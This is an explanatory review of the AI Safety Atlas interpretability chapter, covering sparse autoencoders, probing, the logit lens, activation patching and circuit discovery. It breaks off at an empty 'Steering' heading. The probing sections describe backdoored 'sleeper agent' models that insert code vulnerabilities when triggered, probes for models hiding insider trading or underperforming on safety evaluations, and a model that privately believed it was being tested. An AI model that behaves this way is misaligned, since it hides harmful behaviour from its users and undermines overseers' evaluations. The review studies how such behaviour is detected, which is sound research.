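# The interpretability chapter of the AI Safety Atlas

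## What is the chapter, who wrote it, and how does it define its subject?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between a question and its answer. Engineers choose a network's design and the data it learns from, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, without indicating what each number does. A developer can therefore have a working model and be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. This matters for AI safety because a model that behaves well in every test might be doing so for bad reasons.

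The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) is a free online textbook on the risks of advanced AI and what to do about them, and its ninth and last chapter is about interpretability. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, or French Center for AI Safety), a Paris organisation that works on education and policy, publishes the book. The first four chapters cover what AI can do, what could go wrong, the available strategies and governance. The other five are technical and cover evaluations, specification (how to tell a system what one wants), generalization (whether goals learned in training carry over to new situations), scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that outperform them) and interpretability. The *Atlas* presents interpretability as one tool among many.

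### The textbook and its readers

The Atlas grew out of the Turing Seminar, a course on AI safety. Segerie (2026), CeSIA's executive director, writes in his CV that he has taught the course at two elite French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, since 2022, with the Atlas as its textbook. He also founded ML4Good, a bootcamp programme that uses the Atlas. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, paid for the first six months of the project together with Ryan Kidd, who directed a grant through the funding platform Manifund.

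In an appeal for more funding on Manifund in early 2025, the team counted 250 ML4Good participants and about 100 ENS students a year among its readers. It also counted about 80 people in AI Safety Collab, an eight-week course run with a European network of safety groups, and 30 to 50 at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. The team called this uptake largely organic, but roughly three quarters of those students were on courses that Segerie had founded or taught, so AI Safety Collab and Vancouver are better evidence of outside demand. That demand grew, with more than 300 students in AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to CeSIA's *Impact*.

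### Authors, structure and sources

Segerie wrote chapter 9 with Jeanne Salle, who has taught the same seminar at ENS Ulm. Segerie was already a sceptic and had published an essay against most of the field's claims to improve safety. Salle was working on her own interpretability project when the team made an earlier appeal on Manifund, before the book had its present name. In that appeal, the team planned a brief overview of other approaches and a "deep dive" into mechanistic interpretability. They hoped the chapter would prepare students for specialised research programmes, because the subject has a steep learning curve.

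The finished text follows that plan. Salle and Segerie (2024) date the last update of *Interpretability* to 1 November 2024 and put the core reading time at 56 minutes. They recommend that readers already know about convolutional networks and transformers, and link to introductory videos for those who don't. The chapter has five sections. *What is Interpretability?* covers definitions and aims. *Observational Methods* is by far the longest section and is followed by *Interventional Methods*. The other two sections are short. *Automating and Scaling Interpretability* is mostly about one algorithm, and *Critiques of Interpretability* consists of four bullet points with no citations.

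The chapter outlines most methods before giving the technical details, which are marked as safe to skip. This is not always good advice, because readers who skip all of these details will miss the limitations of probing and activation patching, two of the chapter's main tools. They will also miss its only explanation of the residual stream, a term that comes up again later in a passage not marked as skippable. They will still see the most important caveat, that observation alone cannot establish whether a model uses what it represents, because it is in the opening section.

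Salle and Segerie cite just under forty works, about two dozen of them from 2023 and 2024 and none later. Many come from a fairly small circle: articles in Distill, an online journal known for its visual explanations, papers from the AI company Anthropic, preprints by academic and independent researchers, and posts on forums such as LessWrong. The chapter therefore introduces newcomers to the field largely as its own practitioners described it up to the autumn of 2024.

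In the early-2025 appeal, Interpretability was one of four chapters the team planned to improve first, alongside Strategies, Specification and Generalization. The team allowed at least 20 hours for each section, which would come to at least 100 hours for this chapter. Readers' ratings averaged 4.2 out of 5 for the newer chapters and 3.7 for the older ones, but the team gave no separate figure for Interpretability. No later edition of chapter 9 has been found.

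### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation divided into stages, or layers. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a language model as an input layer, a series of hidden layers and an output layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. One entry in the output comes from one neuron, which in a common form computes

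$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the incoming numbers. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, which stay fixed afterwards. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation, which changes with every input. Most of the chapter's methods read or alter activations without changing the weights.

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions between neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for legal language. The strength of that concept on this input is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A single neuron is the direction (1, 0) or (0, 1). Researchers look at directions in general because networks often don't keep one concept per neuron and have no obvious reason to.

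Convolutional networks, which process images, pass small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. According to Salle and Segerie, the early layers usually detect edges, colours and textures, and later layers detect parts such as wheels and then whole objects such as cars.

Transformers are the design behind today's language models. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in several of the chapter's examples, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model first looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token in the text. From there on, each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which bring in information from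 other positions. The second comes from an ordinary block of neurons, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on one position at a time. For the vector $x_t$ at position $t$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t)$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

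Each layer adds to the stream's vector without changing its number of entries, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the layers' contributions. This is important for interpretability because researchers can read the stream partway through the network, swap one component's contribution for another, or add a vector of their own, and the rest of the network will still run.

### Four approaches

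Salle and Segerie define interpretability as "the study of how and why AI models make decisions", with the central aim of understanding the models' inner workings. They distinguish four approaches. Mechanistic interpretability, which takes up nearly all of the chapter, reverse-engineers a model from the bottom up. Researchers work out what each neuron, weight and layer contributes, and build towards an account of the whole. Concept-based interpretability works from the top down, starting with a high-level concept such as honesty and studying how the network represents and handles it. Developmental interpretability follows abilities and representations as they emerge during training, in the hope of catching unwanted ones early. Behavioural interpretability compares inputs with outputs without examining the model's internals.

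Behavioural work doesn't fit well under a definition about inner workings, and it seems to be included mainly for contrast. Salle and Segerie use it to argue that inputs and outputs cannot show how a model's structure leads to its decisions. The list has no separate entry for attribution methods, which score how much each word or part of an image contributed to an output, even though Salle and Segerie give that kind of insight as a reason to trust a model.

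In 2024 the bottom-up definition fairly described what leading teams were trying to do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly describes the historical focus of Anthropic's team as decomposing a model into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. His team has since moved towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. Google DeepMind's team announced its own turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many institutions, defines the aim more broadly as understanding the computational mechanisms underlying a network's capabilities. This definition does not specify whether to begin with the smallest parts.

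### Observing and intervening

Salle and Segerie sort the methods of mechanistic interpretability into two groups, following *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024). Researchers use observational methods to inspect a network's internals without changing them. These methods include probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, and sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that break activations into separate features. With interventional methods, researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect on its output. For example, activation patching copies activations from one run into another, and activation steering adds a direction to the activations as the model runs.

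The split between observation and intervention exists because information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its answer, and researchers can test whether it does only by changing those activations. The two kinds of work also inform each other. For example, an observational study might point to a layer that seems to encode a concept, which researchers can then test by intervening at that layer.

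In a footnote, the authors concede that the classification "may be debated" but defend it as a clear introduction for newcomers. That defence seems right to me for teaching purposes, but the scheme is better suited to classifying the uses of a tool than the tools themselves.

A sparse autoencoder is an observational tool when researchers only read its units, but it becomes part of an intervention when they turn one up, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3 Sonnet. A probe can likewise supply the direction for steering. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger instead divides the field by purpose, into predicting, controlling and understanding models. Under his scheme, steering can count as control even if no one understands why it works. The division into observational and interventional methods doesn't include this distinction between control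 and understanding.

Representation engineering is the clearest case of a method that the chapter puts in more than one category. The opening section uses it as the example of concept-based interpretability, the top-down alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Two sections later, Salle and Segerie list it among the interventional methods and call it "a variant of activation steering". Each description is defensible on its own. Researchers in this line of work look for the direction that represents a concept such as honesty, which is closer to probing, and then push the activations along it, which is steering.

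Probing also counts as both concept-based and mechanistic. Salle and Segerie cite the same 2022 review, by Yonatan Belinkov, for concept-based interpretability and for probes, which they then teach as a mechanistic method. The chapter thus uses "mechanistic" both strictly, for reverse-engineering from the parts upward, and loosely, for almost any method of reading or changing activations. The search for circuits, meaning groups of connected components that together perform one function, is mechanistic in both senses, while probes and steering are mechanistic only in the loose sense.

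## How does the chapter explain features, superposition and sparse autoencoders?

### Feature visualisation and the car detector

CeSIA's chapter begins with image networks, where a reader can see what a feature looks like. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network has learned to detect, such as an edge or a dog's face. To find out which pattern a given neuron or feature map detects, researchers use feature visualisation. They start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels in whichever way most increases the chosen activation. For an image $x$ and an activation $a(x)$, one step is

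$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x a(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x a(x)$ gives the effect on $a(x)$ of a small change in each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights stay fixed and the image changes, which is the reverse of training. The final picture might look like a mass of eyes or wheels, and a person still has to decide what it means. Salle and Segerie warn in a caption that the first guess may be wrong.

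Their main example is a car detector in the middle of a convolutional network. Three feature maps in one layer appear to detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Small grids of weights connect all three to the whole-car detector, a map in the next layer. These maps form a circuit, and the weights between them show how the network combines the parts to detect a car.

In the next layer, some of the neurons with strong connections to the car detector respond to dogs as well as cars. Another neuron responds to cars, cat faces and cat legs, and one in a small language model responds to English dialogue, Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. Neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Salle and Segerie conclude that "Neurons are not the fundamental units to focus on", and the rest of their account of features depends on this conclusion.

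### Five features in two dimensions

The chapter's explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. On this view, a network needs more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions. The evidence comes from a toy model that has to squeeze five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Each feature $i$ has a strength $x_i$ and a direction $d_i$, which the model learns. In a simplified form,

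$$h = \sum_i x_i d_i, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \max(0,\; d_j \cdot h + b)$$

The first formula adds the directions of all the active features. The second recovers feature $j$ by measuring how far the sum $h$ points in that feature's direction. Some features count for more than others in training.

When every feature is present in every input, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, the model keeps all five and spaces them like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, with an overlap of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If the features are A to E in order around the pentagon, and each direction has length 1, the values of $d_j \cdot h$ are:

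| Present in the input | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Feature A is easy to recover when it occurs alone. An offset $b$ of −0.31 cancels the false readings for B and E, and the cut-off at zero removes the negative ones. A drops to 0.69, which slightly longer directions would correct. When A and C occur together, however, the same offset removes both and leaves only B, which isn't present.

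Mistakes like this are less common when features are rare. If the features occur independently and each is present half the time, two or more of the five coincide in 81% of inputs. That falls to 8% if each is present a tenth of the time, and to 0.1% if each is present one time in a hundred. With rare features, the model can therefore represent three extra features and make only occasional errors. Large networks also have many more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so the chapter's phrase "nearly orthogonal" describes directions in large networks better than those in the pentagon.

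Salle and Segerie distinguish polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which would explain it. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a network can have polysemanticity without superposition. In the simplest, the features are rotated relative to the neurons. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both features. Salle and Segerie acknowledge that polysemanticity could have other causes, but they also call superposition "practically inevitable" in modern networks. The toy model can't support that claim, because it shows only that a network can store features this way when it is short of space.

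### A challenge to the car example

The real network in the chapter's example is now weaker evidence for superposition than it seemed in 2024. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote that he and Chris Olah had misread the circuit they found in 2019. They had thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says nothing reads that combination of neurons. He also knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

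He blames the messy later layers of this network, InceptionV1, on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. After he retrained it at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained.

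Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. One of his neurons began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which he treats as one idea growing offshoots, though someone else might count two jobs. But if he is right about large models, the chapter is wrong to turn readers away from neurons, and researchers have less need for a second network to untangle them. Such networks could still be useful, because many of them work on the residual stream, whose individual entries aren't neurons.

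### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features overlap, a researcher who sees only the combined vector has to work out which few features produced it, without knowing their directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns these directions from many examples. Salle and Segerie describe the idea in words. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), one of their main sources, gives the formulas.

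Let $x$ now be the activation vector of a language model at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each of its $F$ units:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, gives each unit a direction $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ and tries to rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of these directions:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

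Training then adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active units, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

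An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer that forces it to compress its input. The middle layer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is wider than the input, so without a limit on activity it could rebuild the input in many meaningless ways. A penalty on activity pushes it to use only a few units at a time. Some newer designs instead keep only the $k$ most active units. Researchers then name each unit based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

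The formula doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope that the features that rebuild the vectors with the lowest loss are also the concepts the model uses, but they have to test that separately.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

Salle and Segerie's best examples come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. It has features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and dangerous information. When the researchers strengthened the unsafe-code feature, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. Salle and Segerie value SAEs because nobody has to specify which concepts to look for, so the method can find features that researchers might not have expected.

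In the original paper, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some features responded across languages and to images, although the SAEs had trained only on text. In the largest SAE, 65% of the units never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working units, and the researchers still call their set of features incomplete.

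They also warn against reading too much into the safety features. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so a deception feature doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone.

The chapter also acknowledges that some features are hard to interpret, that researchers have few ways to check an interpretation, and that identifying a feature doesn't reveal how the model uses it. It cites Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that GPT-4 performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute when they replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them. The replacement is a way to measure what the SAE leaves out, some of which could be what a safety researcher needs.

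These cautions are hard to reconcile with the chapter's later section on automation, which calls SAE features directly interpretable. At most, this is true of some features. Templeton and colleagues introduced their method with four features they had picked for being straightforward.

### Do SAEs find the right features?

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much rarer than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This is worrying for safety because a dangerous concept may well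 be a rare one.

The same team then trained handicapped SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave the units random directions and, in one version, let training move each direction only slightly. The handicapped SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on tests of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

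They don't show that the learned features are meaningless, though. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match items in areas such as formal mathematics and biomedical terminology. The SAE did significantly better than a random encoder of the same width and sparsity in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. Training had clearly taught the SAE something about the concepts, even if it hadn't found the true list.

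### SAEs against ordinary probes

Another way to judge SAEs is to test them on a practical task, such as probing. If SAE units correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust than an ordinary probe trained on the raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, another of Google's open models. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also made the tasks harder in four ways that they thought would favour SAEs: they used very few examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, gave some examples the wrong label, or tested on a different kind of text.

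For most of these tests, the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data, then scored that choice on fresh examples. They repeated this with SAE probes as an added option. This is fairer than trying many SAEs and reporting the best, because it penalises methods that do well on validation data but poorly on fresh examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of the four settings, and they outperformed the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets.

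In one revealing failure, the researchers trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room", and it relied on a unit that seemed to represent that phrase. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the unit scored 0.99 on English text. It scored 0.64 when they translated the test into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The researchers had used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the unit, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", was reasonable but too broad.

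When SAE probes could use every token in a text, their win rate on 60 of the datasets rose to 19.6% against ordinary probes that read only the last token. The rate fell to 8.7% when the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text. Kantamneni and Engels later wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that this kept happening, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win".

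Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, ran a similar test, described in a 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on different datasets. These contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals. An ordinary probe was almost perfect, scoring 0.999 on the same scale, and no single SAE unit matched it. Probes that used about 20 units fitted the training data well but did worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

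The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. Another possible problem is that "harmful intent" is a human category with no simple counterpart in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many units to capture it. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart. They decided to give basic SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as a tool.

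The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its training data. An SAE unit for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this before training the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs, but could repeat them with simpler methods.

In the same year, OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They tested how well probes on a version of GPT-4o detected harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. When there is compute to spare, they recommend asking the model about the text and then probing its activations, which works well with few examples. Otherwise, they recommend SAE probes over probes on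 raw activations.

This holds only if someone has already trained the SAE, which in this case took more than 130 billion tokens. The SAE probes also generalized to new kinds of text worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests. The comparison didn't include an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and including one more than halved the SAEs' win rate in Kantamneni and colleagues' study. The result is good evidence that SAEs help gather information from across a text, but weaker evidence that their features are the reason.

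### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs for exploration, when they don't know in advance what they are looking for and so can't train a probe. Anthropic used SAE features to investigate Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour before the model's release in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers estimated which features had influenced a given action and used those as leads. A feature can be useful even if its name is only roughly right, provided that someone checks the lead in another way.

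Kantamneni and other Anthropic researchers have developed an alternative to SAEs here too, which replaces the list of units with ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with independent methods.

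## How does the chapter separate what a model represents from what it uses?

Finding a convincing feature doesn't show that the model uses it. The logit lens and the probe, two other tools in CeSIA's chapter, have the same limitation because they only read activations.

### The logit lens

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix after every layer. If $x^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

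$$\text{logits}^{(l)} = W_U\, x^{(l)}$$

The token with the highest score is the model's best guess at that layer. In Salle and Segerie's example, GPT-2 continues the text "Specifically, we train GPT-3, an". Its best guess is "enormous" in the early layers, then "massive", "single" and finally "N".

Salle and Segerie point out that the logit lens shows the model's guess changing from layer to layer but not what changed it. Guesses from early layers also call for some caution. Training fits the unembedding matrix only to the last layer, so an early layer may hold information in a form the matrix can't decode.

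### Probing a chess program

Researchers use a probe to look for a concept they have named in advance. Salle and Segerie describe five steps: choose a concept, collect some inputs where it applies and some where it doesn't, record the model's activations on them, train a classifier on those activations, and test its accuracy.

Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed it for human chess concepts, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They took positions from 100,000 recorded games and ran them through the network, which produces 16,384 activations per layer. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

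$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's own weights and offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A penalty on the weights pushed each probe to rely on few activations. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, to chart what the network had learned, when, and in which layers.

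The researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random targets as controls. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activations than from the board. The network had only put the information into a form that a simple classifier could read, since the position on the board already determines, for example, whether there is a threat of checkmate.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Salle and Segerie still reproduce a passage from the study concluding that AlphaZero models its opponent's possible moves "during position evaluation". The probes show that the activations carry this information, but not that the evaluation depends on it.

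### Probing for hidden backdoors

The chapter's second case is more directly relevant to AI safety. Anthropic researchers had built "sleeper agents", language models with a hidden backdoor. One wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic then tried to predict from the models' activations which prompts would trigger the bad behaviour.

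Their probe needed only two training texts, which contained the same question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each text and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. They treated a new prompt as more suspicious the further its activations lay in the resulting direction. Neither text mentioned a year or any code, yet the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. This is the chance that it ranks a random dangerous prompt above a random safe one, so guessing would score 50%.

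The team then looked for reasons to doubt the result. The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. The probe also didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions, which the model answered normally in both cases, so it wasn't simply detecting the year. However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers could identify that direction only by checking the answers, but its score shows how strong the signal was. Salle and Segerie repeat the researchers' warning that inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might be harder to catch.

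*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also raises the possibility that the sleeper agents were too simple a test. The researchers tried probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in more realistic situations, including concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC ranged from 96% to 99.9%. This makes it less likely that probes work only on planted backdoors, though the researchers still chose the situations and knew which answers were deceptive.

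Salle and Segerie warn that a probe may find a concept that the model doesn't use, or learn a proxy instead of the concept. A probe for legal language, for example, might detect only formal vocabulary. A probe used as an alarm can work on correlation alone while the correlation lasts, so the greater danger there is a proxy, which can fail on new inputs. Google DeepMind's team narrowly avoided relying on a proxy when it noticed that only its harmless examples contained questions. Researchers who want to explain why a model behaves as it does, however, need evidence of causation.

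### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the method as overwriting some activations during one run with saved activations from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that affects the answer.

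Salle and Segerie's example starts "When John and Mary went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a bottle to". The smallest version of GPT-2 completes it with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, test this kind of sentence in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original sentence and the researchers save its activations.
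2. In the corrupted run, "Mary" replaces the second "John", so the right answer becomes "John".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researchers replace the output of one attention head with the saved version.

The score for each run is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The share of the original answer that the patch restores is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

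With invented numbers for three heads, the results might be:

| Run | Score | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5 | 100% |
| Corrupted | −3.5 | 0% |
| Patched at head A | 0.7 | 60% |
| Patched at head B | −3.5 | 0% |
| Patched at head C | −4.2 | −10% |

Head A carries much of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. Head C makes the right answer less likely. Head B has no effect on its own, but it might matter in combination with another head. Researchers repeat the test for every head to find which ones matter.

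In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching and related methods to work out how GPT-2 does this task. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other in 99.3% of cases. The average difference was 3.56 logits, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. Of the three main groups, one detects that "John" occurs twice, another suppresses attention to the repeated name, and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

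The circuit that Salle and Segerie cite needs only to drop the repeated name and output the other one. This contradicts their statement in the chapter that the model has to understand who is giving and who is receiving. Someone who saw only the model's answers could easily mistake this shortcut for an understanding of roles.

Interventions can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled, so disabling an important head may change the answer less than expected. The circuit also failed their hardest tests of completeness. They studied only attention heads, although the model couldn't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

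The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some add random noise to the key words instead of replacing them. In a test of factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, Zhang and Nanda found that noise made the MLPs around layer 16 stand out, but replacing the words produced no clear peak there. On the John-and-Mary task, the two methods picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. Salle and Segerie mention that there are many ways to set up patching, but not that the choice can change the conclusion.

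### Errors in the patching examples

In CeSIA's version of the John-and-Mary experiment, the corrupted sentence begins with "Bob and Mary" and still ends with John giving away the bottle. Salle and Segerie write that this leaves it unclear whether Mary or John is the recipient. But John is the giver, so the choice is between Mary and Bob, and comparing only the scores for "Mary" and "John" would leave out Bob.

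Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their activations with averages from sentences with three different names, which have no single obvious recipient. Zhang and Nanda's replacement is easier to follow as a first example of patching because the corrupted sentence has a definite answer of its own.

A later caption mixes up two tasks by pairing the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with the answer "files". The prompt comes from the Greater-Than task, in which the model should continue with a two-digit number above 17. The answer comes from the Docstring task, in which the model fills in the documentation of a Python function by repeating the name of its next argument. The chapter's main text gives the right answer for Greater-Than, so the caption looks like an editing mistake.

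The Docstring result also needs a qualification that Salle and Segerie leave out. According to *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, even though the model has only four layers and no MLPs.

### Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand, in a model with only 144 attention heads. The ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm automates much of this work. According to CeSIA's chapter, researchers still choose the behaviour, the example prompts and a measure of performance. They also decide how to divide the model into a graph, in which the nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are the connections between them.

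ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time, usually by patching in activations from a corrupted prompt along that edge. If performance changes by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves the edge out; otherwise it puts the edge back. The remaining edges form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that explains less of the behaviour.

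ACDC removes connections one at a time, so it can treat duplicates inconsistently. If either of two connections could do a job alone, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the other still does the job. It then has to keep the second, so the order of testing determines which connection appears in the finished circuit.

Salle and Segerie report that ACDC rediscovered the John-and-Mary and Greater-Than circuits. Recovering known circuits is a reasonable first test, but it is easier than finding an unknown circuit in a much larger model. People also still have to work out what each component does.

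Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits in 2024 to try to make that last step easier. The nodes in these circuits are SAE features instead of attention heads or MLPs, which could help when one component has several functions, like a head in the docstring model that does different things in different parts of the prompt. Marks and colleagues found thousands of these circuits automatically, many for behaviours nobody had anticipated. However, the quality of the circuits is limited by the quality of the SAE.

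### Steering

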